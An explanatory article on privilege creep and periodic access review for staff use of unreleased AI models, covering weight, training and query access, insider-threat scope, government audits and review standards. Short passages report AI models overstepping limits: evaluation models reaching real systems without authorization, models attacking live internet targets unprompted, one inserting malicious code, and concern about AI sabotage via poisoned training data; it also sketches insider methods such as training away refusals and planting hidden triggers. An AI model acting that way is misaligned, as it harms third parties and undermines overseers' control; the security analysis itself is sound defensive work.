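# Privilege creep and periodic access review for staff use of unreleased AI models

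## What access to an unreleased model consists of

Staff at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, work with each new model before the public does. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, this period lasts weeks or months, which developers spend on safety testing, evaluation and revision. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Delays can extend the period, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company postponed its newest model in November 2026 and might do so again in January. Anthropic also has no plan to release a system it calls Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

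Before releasing a model, the developer has to decide which employees can use it and how. Internal model access is a staff member's ability to copy, train, modify or query a model that the company has not released. People usually receive it for a project and often keep it after the project ends. Privilege creep is the build-up of such leftover permissions as a person changes teams and projects. The usual remedy is an access review, a periodic check in which a reviewer confirms or removes each permission. These terms come from general computer security and are older than the AI companies. The facts about AI developers come mostly from Anthropic's reports and commentary on them, so they describe one company.

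### Four kinds of access

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, which the developer stores in very large files (several terabytes, in Anthropic's case). Anyone who copies them out of the company has the model permanently. They can run it on rented hardware where nobody logs the requests, and they can train it further until it stops refusing. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten controls that protect weights. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive networks, which makes copying slower and more likely to be noticed. Another requires a second employee to approve each request for access. The pressure on these controls will probably grow. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes off easier routes to an unfiltered model, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's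 next report.

Permission to run training jobs lets a researcher alter a model, even if she never handles its files. A training job loads a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training, changes it and writes out a new one. The researcher could train away the model's refusals or teach it a hidden behaviour that appears only on a certain cue, and later models that start from her checkpoint may inherit the change. Anthropic's published concern is mainly that an AI model might tamper with training in this way, and its February list of sabotage pathways includes poisoned training data for future models. A person with the same permission could do it too. Damage can also be accidental. ai.rud.is reports that an employee's AI agent, working on a cluster with very sensitive resources, deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake. None of Anthropic's ten controls is specific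 to training jobs, although several presumably cover the machines that run them.

For most staff, access probably means querying. Anthropic wrote in February that it had deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, and that its staff used the model across research, training and security work. A person who queries a model sends text to an internal service and receives text back, while the weights stay on the server. She can leak the model's capabilities, use it for private ends, or distil it, which means saving its outputs and training another model on them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August definition counts a distillation attack as successful when the attacker gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copy improves on high-risk tests such as coding and cyber-offence. Ten thousand transcripts is not many for an employee who runs automated agents all day.

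A major advantage of query access for the developer is that it can be switched off. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them query Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never reached the weights, so they kept only the answers they had saved.

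The remaining kind of access is querying a reduced-safeguard model, a version that runs without some of the released model's refusals or filters. Developers need such versions because they learn little about what a model can do if it declines the test task. Anthropic's February report has a section on a variant of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. Someone with this access who means harm can get help that the public version would refuse, without stealing anything.

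Evaluators have unintentionally seen some of what these versions can do. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026 on models with safeguards removed. Without being asked to, the models acted against real targets on the live internet in ten of those runs, and one tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

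Access to models with reduced safeguards can also spread much further than anyone intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes eleven months in which Anthropic's human-feedback contractors worked without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had this access, and only the vendors had vetted them. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, but the setting that turned off the classifiers had also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

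Some of these four kinds of access make others possible. Someone who steals the weights and has enough hardware can do everything else on the list, and a researcher who can run training jobs can make her own reduced-safeguard model. But someone who can only query the model cannot get the weights without breaking into the server.

### How a permission reaches a person

Companies usually grant permissions in named bundles called roles, each covering everyone who does a certain job. When a researcher joins a team that tests a new model, for example, her manager adds her account to the team's group. The group has a role that includes permission to query the model. The resource, meaning what the permission applies to, is the model's internal service. The researcher can now query the model, although nobody made a decision about her access specifically.

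*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne, Feinstein and Youman, 1996) gives the standard account of this arrangement. In its basic model, an administrator assigns users and permissions to roles, and users have permissions only through their roles. A user opens a session by logging in and can activate only the roles she needs for the work at hand. Two extensions matter in large organizations. Roles can inherit from one another, so a senior role includes the permissions of a junior one, and the organization can set constraints, such as barring anyone from holding both the role that requests a payment and the role that approves it.

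Assigning access through roles lets an administrator update the permissions of everyone who holds a role by changing it once. It also makes a person's actual permissions hard to see, because a list that shows her as a member of an evaluation group does not show which models the group can access.

It helps to break access down into single grants. A grant is a record that gives one person or account one permission on one resource, and it has five fields. The entries below are invented.

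| Holder | Permission | Resource | Start date | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | copy | weights of model X | 2 March | none |
| Researcher A | run training jobs | a checkpoint of model X | 2 March | 30 April |
| Researcher B | query | internal service for model X | 10 March | none |
| Researcher B | query | reduced-safeguard version of model X | 10 March | 24 March |

By this count, a group of 40 people whose role carries three permissions on each of two models holds 240 grants, all of which an administrator created with a few entries.

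None of the five fields records why the holder needs the permission. This matters because grants are supposed to follow the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the principle its classic form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

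The access that least privilege allows changes as a person's job changes. Researcher B may need permission to query model X on 10 March but no longer need it by June. If nobody has removed the permission by then, it is a stale grant, meaning one still in force after the need for it has ended.

The end date field determines whether access expires if everyone forgets about it. Standing access has no end date, so it stays in force until someone removes it. A time-limited grant ends on a set date unless someone renews it. A session limit ends only the session and leaves the grant in place. Anthropic makes privileged cloud users authenticate again every hour, which shortens the time in which a thief can use a stolen login, but the rightful holder can keep logging in for as long as the grant lasts.

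### Why the number of holders matters

An outsider who wants a model's weights can bribe or threaten anyone with access to them, or steal that person's login. People with access may also misuse it themselves. Suppose each holder has the same small chance *p* of being the source of a breach in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is 4.9 per cent with fifty holders and 18.1 per cent with two hundred. This value of *p* is only illustrative, and real holders are neither equally exposed nor independent. But if 150 of those two hundred people have finished the work they needed access for, most of the risk comes from people whose access no longer benefits the developer.

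Anthropic's security standard gives a more specific reason to count the people with access. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rules for managing catastrophic risk, describes two tiers of protection for its current models. The stronger tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), aims to protect weights against most attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies, and it covers "unsophisticated insiders". It does not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic says in its February report that defending against them would take more security investment than it has yet made.

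Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by permissions rather than by skill. According to a footnote in the report, the term covers any insider who has persistent access to the systems that process weights or who "can request time-limited access" to them. Someone with modest technical ability and a forgotten access grant therefore belongs to the group that the standard leaves out. Each person who keeps access they no longer need adds to that group, and revoking the grant removes them from it only if they also lose the ability to request access again.

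The wording is not quite settled. An appendix to the same report excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to such systems, and does not mention people who can only request access. The footnote seems the safer guide because it is the explicit definition. Anthropic also does not specify what counts as access to a system that processes weights. Permission to copy weights surely counts, and permission to run training jobs very likely does. Ordinary querying probably does not, although the server processes weights to answer the query.

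Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to ai.rud.is, which adds that Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. The commentary does not quote a definition, so it is unclear whether the February footnote carried over unchanged. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and models. It also describes Anthropic's weight security as "still stuck at ASL-3".

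The exclusion had already caused an argument. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic's promise to protect weights against corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies also operate data centres where Claude models run, so some of their people could get close to the weights. The post argues that Anthropic is probably not well protected against them.

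Anthropic staff answered that the policy's May 2025 update had put this threat out of scope. That update excluded insiders with persistent or time-limited access. The group excluded in February is slightly broader because it also includes people who can only request access. One staff member added that employees of partner companies who can physically access the machines, but have no authorized access to weights, remain in scope. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against them, though he said he did not know all the details. He also said that "out of scope" does not mean "permitted", and that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded person as a security incident.

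The critic was not satisfied, and his main objection is understandable. The standard requires protection good enough to stop managers at the cloud companies unless they have authorized access, in which case they count as sophisticated insiders despite working for a competitor. He thought this might leave hundreds of people with both opportunity and motive, then conceded that it might be only tens. An outsider cannot determine the number without knowing who has access to what.

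Access to a model's weights can involve several separate permissions. A person may be authorized to work with the weights on one machine but not to move them to another or use them without extensive logging. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider treats these permissions alike.

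## How staff accumulate access as they change teams and projects

When someone joins or leaves an organization, human resources records the date for payroll, and that record can prompt someone to add or remove permissions. A change of team or project is easier to miss because the person keeps her salary and login, and if she changes only project, she may keep her manager too. Unless somebody tells the administrators about the change, she keeps her old access when she receives access for the new work.

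Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), interviewed 13 people who managed access to file systems or buildings at five organizations. At one university, an administrator had linked the door-card system to the registrar's records, so people automatically gained access to shared facilities when they arrived and lost it when they left the university. Each department managed access to its own rooms. Someone who moved from one laboratory to another would presumably have kept their old access until the department heard about the move. Six of the 13 described occasions when nobody had told them about a personnel change that should have altered someone's access.

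That sample included no for-profit companies and no very large organizations, but US government auditors have found the same gap in larger ones. DHS OIG (2022), the inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security, found that the federal immigration service (USCIS) had no process to adequately verify people's access after they transferred between offices. DHS OIG (2023) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did not consistently remove access when staff left or changed positions. It recommended that ICE develop a process to identify all transferred employees and check their group access as soon as the old position ends, which suggests that ICE probably had no dependable list of the people who had moved.

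Staff can also keep access after they leave, even when there is a deadline for removing it. The Department of Homeland Security plans to cancel a departing worker's identity card, which opens both buildings and computer systems, within 18 hours. According to FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors*, auditors looked at 137,375 cardholders who left between fiscal years 2018 and 2021. The department had revoked 51 per cent of the cards on time and 22 per cent late, and may never have revoked the other 27 per cent.

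When someone leaves, an auditor can compare the departure date with the date their access was cancelled and count the failures. A move between teams is harder to check because the person should keep some access, and only someone who knows both jobs can say which. They may also need the old access for a while. Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, in *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (2007), give the example of an accounts clerk who keeps the right to write cheques after a promotion so that he can help out at busy times. That is sensible when he moves, but usually nobody decides when the access should end.

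### Why people report missing access but not surplus access

When people lack access they need for their work, they complain. Bauer and colleagues were interviewing a network administrator they call Ralf when he got a call about an employee who was covering for someone in another department and couldn't log in to that person's computer. Ralf worked out the problem from memory and told his assistant how to fix it before the call ended.

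People rarely call to report surplus access. Somebody may at least notice when it lets a person into a room. Kevin, another administrator in the study, said that a few times a year he got an email asking whether a certain person was allowed in a certain room, because someone had just seen them there and wasn't pleased. But colleagues won't happen to see that a researcher can still query a model from her last project.

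A researcher may not know which of her permissions she no longer uses. Members of Sinclair's team spent three weeks in the security group of an investment bank that was finishing a large review of its staff's permissions. The bank first asked employees to give up any access they didn't need, and they gave up 15 per cent of their access to applications, more than the security staff had expected. Some of them then couldn't do their jobs, because they hadn't recognized the description of a program they used or hadn't known that one application depended on another. If people can't identify the permissions they use, they are unlikely to notice the ones they have stopped using.

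Administrators also get feedback when access is too narrow but not when it is too broad. When a user reports that the system has refused her, the administrator changes the settings until she can get in, and neither of them can tell from that whether the change also opened anything else. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, discuss anecdotal evidence that administrators often grant too much when they fix a refusal. Shen, in *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis*, adds that such mistakes may go unnoticed until a security incident.

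An administrator who removes access by mistake also interrupts someone's work and gets the blame, while leaving unneeded access in place causes him no immediate trouble. In some workplaces, caution about removal is reasonable. Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, describe medical institutions that let every authenticated clinician see any patient's data, because excessive restriction could lead to deaths. AI research seldom involves such emergencies, but denying someone access during a large training run could waste expensive computing time, and a manager with a launch date will probably prefer too much access to too little.

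### The routes by which access builds up

The quickest way to give a newcomer access is to copy a colleague's permissions. Large investment banks have thousands of systems, and hardly anyone can list the permissions a given job requires. Sinclair and colleagues found that a common solution was to copy the permissions of the "most well-endowed person in the department". The newcomer then gets everything that person has accumulated, including permissions left over from jobs the newcomer never did. The excess grows with repeated copying. Suppose the best-equipped member of a team holds 20 permissions and needs 12. A newcomer copies all 20 and adds three for her own work. If the next newcomer copies her, he starts with 23. Removing the unneeded permissions from the first person doesn't remove them from the two newcomers.

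Nested groups can give staff access that the approving manager doesn't know about. In many systems, one group can belong to another, and members of the first receive the permissions of both. A manager who adds a researcher to an evaluations group may not know that it belongs to a wider testing group, or that someone once gave the testing group permission to query a reduced-safeguard model. Removing the researcher from the evaluations group doesn't end her access to that model if she also belongs to the testing group through another team.

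Even specialists find group permissions confusing. Sinclair and Smith report that Steve Crocker, a computer scientist, regularly asks trainee administrators to write a file-permission policy for a simple business structure. Every trainee produces one, but on closer examination none of them works as it should.

Staff also gain access quickly during launches and incidents. Kevin kept a spare code on each laboratory's keypad to read over the phone to maintenance or security staff at night. He changed it the next day, which ended everyone's emergency access at once. Adding an engineer to a group during an outage is just as fast, but no similar step removes the engineer the next day. Ralf disliked exceptions partly because it was hard to remember that they existed. A finance professional told Sinclair and Smith that the need to grant access quickly had led to shared passwords and "spaghetti" access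 controls, so nobody knew who had access to what, or why.

People ask for broad roles when they can't find narrow ones. The head of information security at a very large retail bank told Sinclair and colleagues that a team had spent two years creating 11,000 roles to control nearly 22,000 applications. Staff at another firm estimated that its existing applications would need far more simple roles than the firm had employees. A researcher who wants to query one version of one model could search a catalogue that large, or she could request a broad role she knows will work.

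Administrators have their own reason to keep roles broad. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) argues that organizations often create broad roles for fear of slowing people down. The paper is a company white paper promoting an alternative, but the claim fits what the field researchers heard. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is an extreme case. FedScoop reports that all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users had access to a highly privileged service account, an account meant for software. Any of them could have changed passwords or other people's permissions. When access is that broad, changing teams hardly matters, because everyone has more access than they need from the first day.

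A reorganization can leave no manager in a position to withdraw a permission. The new manager doesn't know what the old access was for, and the old manager no longer has a reason to think about it. In banks where people report to several managers for different projects, Sinclair and colleagues found that it was often unclear who should approve access. One bank's organization also kept changing during its access review. One business group of 3,000 people had 1,000 structural changes within a few months, and in another, 158 people changed jobs within a few weeks. Reviewers could finish only because they worked from a snapshot, which they updated a few times.

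The listed owner may even have left. Fred, who managed files at the same university as Henry, let only a folder's listed owner decide who could use it. Fairly often that person no longer worked there, and to find out who had taken over, Fred had to ask an administrative assistant.

A person's access can also widen in a way particular to AI development, without anyone issuing a new grant. Training produces a series of checkpoints, and storage systems commonly let an administrator set permissions on a folder that also apply to files added later. If a company saves the checkpoints of its next model in the folder it used for the last one, everybody who could copy the old weights can copy the new ones. Something similar happens when an engineer sets up a service for a new model by duplicating the previous service's settings, including its list of permitted users. The number of grants on record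 may not change, even though they now give access to something more valuable. This is an inference from how file storage usually works, as AI developers do not appear to have published how they set permissions on new checkpoints.

### An invented example: three teams in 18 months

Suppose a researcher joins an AI developer and spends six months each on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a model), evaluations and safety research. Model W is the company's previous model, model X is in development when she arrives, and model Y follows X. All the access she receives is standing access, and nobody revokes any of it.

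| Grant | How she got it | Months 1–6, pretraining | Months 7–12, evaluations | Months 13–18, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy weights, shared checkpoint folder | team role | needed | left over | left over |
| Run training jobs, model X | team role | needed | left over | left over |
| Query model X | team role | needed | needed | left over |
| Copy weights, model W | copied from a colleague | not needed | left over | left over |
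| Query reduced-safeguard model X | team role | – | needed | needed |
| Query reduced-safeguard model W | nested group | – | not needed | left over |
| Run training jobs, reduced-safeguard model X | launch week | – | needed for one week | left over |
| Query model Y | broad role | – | – | needed |
| Run training jobs, model Y | broad role | – | – | needed |
| Query reduced-safeguard model Y | broad role | – | – | not needed |
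| **Held / needed / surplus at the end of the period** | | **4 / 3 / 1** | **7 / 2 / 5** | **10 / 3 / 7** |

An employee has access she doesn't need from her first day because her manager copied the access of a colleague who had worked on model W. When she moves to evaluations, she gains two grants through the team's groups but needs only one. Shortly before the launch of model X, the team has to repeat a test that involves further training, so an administrator gives her permission for the week, and nobody revokes it afterwards. Two grants that let her copy weights and one that let her train model X have also outlasted their purpose.

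On the safety team she studies whether training can hide a behaviour in model Y, and compares the results with the reduced-safeguard version of model X. One of her old grants is therefore still useful, and removing all her previous access on the day she moved would have interrupted her work. She couldn't find a role that covered only querying and training model Y, so she asked for the general safety research role, which also gave her access to another reduced-safeguard model.

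After 18 months she holds ten grants but needs only three, and she never needed more than three at once, even in launch week. The oldest unneeded grant is probably the most dangerous. It dates from her first week and gives her access to the shared folder. While she was in evaluations, the company began saving model Y's checkpoints there, so she can now copy the weights of its newest model. She hasn't opened the folder for a year and may not know that model Y is there.

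Some leftover permissions matter because of what she can do by combining them with others. When she tested model X as an evaluator, she could still run training jobs on it, so she could have planted a hidden behaviour and then left out the test that would expose it. Sinclair and colleagues use the term "toxic combination" for permissions that together allow a user to break the law or violate ethical rules, and they say one cause is failing to end old access after a transfer or promotion.

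The best-known case is that of Société Générale, which reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion in 2008. According to Bauer and colleagues, who rely on a trade magazine, the employee responsible had moved from monitoring trades in a compliance job to making them. He used his knowledge of the controls, along with access that the bank had not removed, to trade far beyond company limits. Removing that access promptly would have taken away only part of what he used, because he would still have known the controls.

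### Measurements of surplus access

No AI developer appears to have published how many of its access grants are stale, or how many staff kept access after changing teams. The available figures come from government agencies, banks, and surveys by companies that sell access-control products.

The most careful counts mainly concern people who left. HSToday reports that auditors tested a statistical sample of USCIS staff who had left in fiscal year 2021 and found that 98 of 297 still had network access. DHS OIG's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023) and Domestic Preparedness' *ICE Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* give figures for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and ICE, respectively. Only the CBP audit, as ExecutiveGov describes it, also gives a figure for transfers.

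| Agency | People or accounts examined | What auditors found | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCIS | staff who left | still had network access | 33% | HSToday |
| FEMA | accounts of staff who left | active after the last workday | 75% | DHS OIG |
| ICE | accounts of staff who left | active after the last workday | 84% | Domestic Preparedness |
| CBP | employee accounts after departure | not promptly disabled | 20% | ExecutiveGov |
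| CBP | employees who transferred | kept access they no longer needed | 17% | ExecutiveGov |

These figures do not show that moves leave more surplus access than departures. CBP's two rates are close, and they measure different things. The departure rate includes accounts that the agency disabled a few days late, while the rate for moves counts permissions that staff still hold. The case for treating moves as the weak point depends more on the missing processes at USCIS and ICE, and on how often people move, since a person may change projects many times before leaving an employer.

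The CBP figure gives a rough idea of how surplus access accumulates. If each move has an independent 17 per cent chance of leaving someone with surplus access, and nobody ever removes it, the chance that she has some after five moves is 1 − 0.83<sup>5</sup>, or about 61 per cent. A researcher who changes projects every four months makes five moves in 20 months. The rate at an AI developer could be much higher or lower, and a transfer between government posts is a more formal event than a change of research project. The 17 per cent may be an undercount, because CBP's access management system did not cover all its applications.

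The best measurement of surplus access at a bank comes from the review that Sinclair and colleagues observed. It covered the applications that matter for compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, and cut most employees' active permissions by 30 to 50 per cent. This figure probably overestimates the surplus somewhat, because some people lost permissions they needed. Participation was low in certain business units, so the result may not hold for the whole bank.

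Later sources have overstated another figure from the same paper. Bank staff cited examples to the researchers in which 50 to 90 per cent of the people with access to a particular data store also had old access they no longer needed. These were selected examples, not survey results. Schneier's *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* presents the range as an estimate by M. Eric Johnson, one of the paper's co-authors, of the share of employees in large organizations who have too much access. Tuck School of Business' later *A Longer Leash* presents it as the finding of a 2008 study of an investment bank. Johnson may have had other data, but the field study supports only the weaker claim about selected examples.

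Schneier also writes that Johnson could predict how long someone had worked at an organization from how much access they had. The field study reports a milder version, a joke among IT staff that you can trace a person's career through their permissions. If the prediction did work, it would be good evidence of creep, because it would link excess access to length of employment rather than to a bad decision at hiring. The evidence would still need to account for seniority, since experienced people often need more access.

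Sinclair (2013), in *Access Control In and For the Real World*, later extended the fieldwork to 52 participants from four companies in finance, software and healthcare. She concluded that current practice was "dysfunctional at best". Her studies were qualitative, so they don't measure how often staff accumulate access, but they are somewhat more relevant to AI developers than the bank study because they include the software industry.

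Surveys by vendors give larger numbers. CloudEagle.ai, which sells access-management software, surveyed 1,000 chief information officers and security chiefs. According to TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise*, the survey reported that half of employees have excessive privileges, and 48 per cent of respondents admitted that former staff still had access. *IT firms report widespread data risks* describes a 2008 survey of 700 US IT practitioners, commissioned by the vendor Aveksa, in which 78 per cent thought that employees got access to data they didn't need. Both surveys show that people in the field consider the problem common, but they don't measure how common it is, because respondents gave opinions and nobody checked their systems.

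The vendor Varonis examined systems for its *2021 Data Risk Report* (2021), analysing four billion files at 56 financial firms, and found that the average employee had access to nearly 11 million of them. No one needs 11 million files for their job, so most of that access is surplus in some sense. But the figure doesn't distinguish between access that everyone had from the start and access that employees gained by changing teams or projects, and the two need different remedies.

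### Microsoft's old test account

A breach at Microsoft shows what an attacker can do with privileges that are no longer needed. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later. It attributed the attack to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The attackers tried a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid a lockout. They got into an old account with no second login check. It was in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud not used for live work. From there they took over an old test application that used OAuth, a standard that lets a program reach data with its own permissions. The application still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The attackers created more applications and a new user account to approve them, then used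 the old application to grant the new applications a role that opens mailboxes. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call* (2024), they read the mailboxes of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, among others.

In Microsoft's account of the breach, the elevated access belonged to the application, and Microsoft does not explain how the application got it. Somebody may have granted all of it on the first day for a test that needed it, so the breach is better evidence about leftover access than about how access accumulates. Bistolfi and colleagues call the case a textbook example of privilege creep and write that the test account had amassed elevated privileges over time, but Microsoft's account doesn't support that. The missing second login check was also a cause of the breach. Microsoft says its current policy would require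 that check if the same team set up the tenant today.

As with privilege creep, nobody in this case had a pressing reason to check the access. An old test application generates no complaints if it works or if no one uses it. After the breach, Microsoft advised other organizations to audit the privileges of every user and application, and to look hardest at those attached to identities that are unknown or no longer in use.

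## How a periodic access review works and who requires it

A periodic access review is the audit that Microsoft recommended after its breach, repeated on a schedule. Security staff also call it recertification. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which applies to businesses that handle card payments, is one of several standards that require it.

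After 18 months on three teams, the invented researcher from the previous section held ten access grants but needed only three. Suppose her employer now reviews everyone's access to its models.

### Listing what people hold

The organizers first decide which resources and people the review will cover. At an AI developer, the resources include weight storage, training clusters, internal query services and reduced-safeguard models. The people should include contractors and outside evaluators as well as employees. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "access persistence" among seven security risks of letting outside evaluators work with frontier models. The list comes from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so it shows what specialists worry about, not how often access persistence occurs.

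A common mistake at this stage is to leave out resources that nobody has recorded, such as a query service that a team may set up for a new checkpoint the week after the organizers draw up their list. ISO 27002, the guidance that accompanies the international security standard ISO 27001, has separate controls for access rights and for the inventory of information and related assets, as listed in the contents of an identical national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). Training produces new checkpoints continually, so an AI developer may find the inventory harder to keep up to date than the list of people.

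Next, the organizers export the access grants from every system in scope as of a single date. A system that keeps its own permissions needs a separate export, which is easy to forget. For example, a review that relied on the access management system at US Customs and Border Protection would have looked complete but missed the applications outside that system.

The export may also list groups instead of single grants. The researcher's ten grants might appear as five lines: the pretraining role, the evaluations group, the safety research role, and two permissions she holds individually. Even if the reviewer judges all five lines correctly, she ends the review with five grants, two of them surplus. He removes the other five by rejecting the pretraining role and the two individual permissions. He has to keep the evaluations group because she still needs to query the reduced-safeguard version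 of model X, but the group also lets her query the reduced-safeguard version of model W. He also has to keep the safety research role, which includes access to model Y that she doesn't need.

The list also goes out of date during the review. If staff change projects every four months, at evenly spread times, about a third of them will move during a six-week review. The organizers may therefore have to update the list partway through, as the bank in Sinclair's study did.

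### Choosing the reviewer

A good decision depends on whether the holder still needs the permission and how much harm it could do, and different people tend to know these two things.

| Reviewer | Knowledge of the need | Knowledge of the risk | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | good for current work, poor for earlier teams | usually little | keeps a permission because its name means nothing to them |
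| Owner of the model or system | knows which teams should use it, but not always who has left them | usually the best | keeps people who moved without telling the owner |
| Holder | knows her own work best | knows little about how permissions combine | keeps access in case it proves useful, or gives up access she needs |
| Central security team | very little | good on attacks and combinations of permissions | removes access that a project depends on |

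This comparison is a judgement based on how the jobs work, because nobody appears to have measured which reviewer decides best inside an AI developer. The field studies support parts of it, such as the finding that holders tend to give up access they need.

The PCI Security Standards Council suggests that a direct manager could review the team's access every month and a senior manager could do so every quarter. It also suggests naming "data owners" to monitor access to the data related to their jobs. Monthly review by a direct manager suits an office where that manager assigns the work better than a research organization, where the person who runs a project may not manage everyone on it.

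It seems better for an AI developer to choose the reviewer by the kind of permission. The owner of a model could decide who may copy its weights or query its reduced-safeguard version, since few people ought to have these permissions and a mistake could do serious harm. Project leads could decide on ordinary querying. The person who holds a permission could write a sentence about what she uses it for, but she would not make the final decision. The security team would prepare the list of permissions for review and look for dangerous combinations.

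The researcher's current manager knows that she no longer works on pretraining, but probably doesn't know that the shared checkpoint folder she can still access now contains the weights of model Y. The folder's owner knows about model Y, but may not know that she moved a year ago.

### From a line on the list to a removed permission

A reviewer usually sees each grant as a line with a person's name, the name of a group or permission, and buttons to keep or remove it. This is often too little information for a decision. NIST, the US standards agency, states in its catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), that periodic review is necessary to determine whether the rationale for assigning a privilege remains valid. An ordinary grant record leaves out the rationale, so the reviewer can't check it.

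A more useful line would show what the permission allows today, when the holder last used it, why she received it and who approved it. It could also show how dangerous the permission is. Hurel and colleagues' matrix, which assigns each type of evaluator access an indicative severity for each kind of risk, is a possible starting point. A developer would have to adapt it for staff.

Software can handle much of this work. Microsoft offers scheduled access reviews in Entra, its identity service, and presents them as a way to meet the card industry's requirement. But such a tool probably won't include permissions that an engineer sets directly inside a training cluster, unless someone connects the cluster to it.

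The reviewer then records a decision. Many forms allow only "keep" and "remove", so a reviewer who doesn't know has to guess. It helps to add "narrow this" and "I can't tell". The organizers must also decide what happens to a line that nobody answers. NIST tells organizations to take "appropriate corrective actions" when they cannot revalidate a need, so an unanswered line is a problem to resolve, though NIST's wording does not require removal. Treating silence as approval leaves the problem unresolved and adds to the other reasons reviewers approve nearly everything.

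When a reviewer rejects a grant, the person keeps the access until somebody changes the system. In many organizations the rejection creates a ticket, and an administrator makes the change by hand. The administrator may close the ticket without making the change, or remove the person from one group while another still gives them the same permission. An automatic process that copies group membership from a personnel database may add the person back the next morning. The reliable check is to export the grants again a few days later and look for every one that a reviewer rejected.

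After the review, the organizers keep evidence for auditors. The card industry's assessors interview the people responsible and examine the documented results. A complete file would contain the original export, each decision with its date and the reviewer's name, and a later export showing that the rejected grants are gone. The later export is usually the weak point. An organization can have years of managers' signatures proving that someone made decisions, but no proof that the removals happened.

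### What the standards require

Four widely used standards cover access review, and they differ in how much they leave to the organization. NIST's catalogue is written mainly for US federal systems and leaves each organization to set its own review interval. ISO 27001 is a certifiable standard for running a security programme, and AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.5.18* reproduces its one-sentence control on access rights. SOC 2 is a type of audit report on a service company's controls. It uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), published as *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023).

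| Rule | What the organization reviews | How often | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-2 | accounts, for compliance with its account rules | it chooses | the general account rules apply |
| NIST AC-6(7) | privileges of the roles or users it selects | it chooses | reassign or remove privileges if necessary |
| ISO 27001:2022, 5.18 | access rights to information and related assets | no interval given | modify and remove rights according to its own policy |
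| PCI DSS 7.2.4 | all user accounts and their privileges, including vendors' | at least every six months | address inappropriate access; management acknowledges that the rest is appropriate |
| SOC 2 | systems it uses to provide products or services | no fixed interval | meet objectives that management sets |

Under NIST's AC-2 control, a reviewer checks whether an account follows the rules, for example whether it belongs to an authorized user, while under AC-6(7) the reviewer checks whether the person still needs each privilege. The researcher's account would pass the AC-2 check because she is a current employee and someone approved all her access at some point. Only the AC-6(7) check would find the seven grants she no longer needs. AC-2 also requires organizations to notify account managers when people transfer or their need to know changes, so NIST does not rely on periodic review alone.

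Other rules can specify the details that NIST leaves blank. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Its strictest level requires a review of all users with privileges at least once a year, according to Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Review of User Privileges (M)(H)*. Someone who changes projects every four months could move three times between annual reviews.

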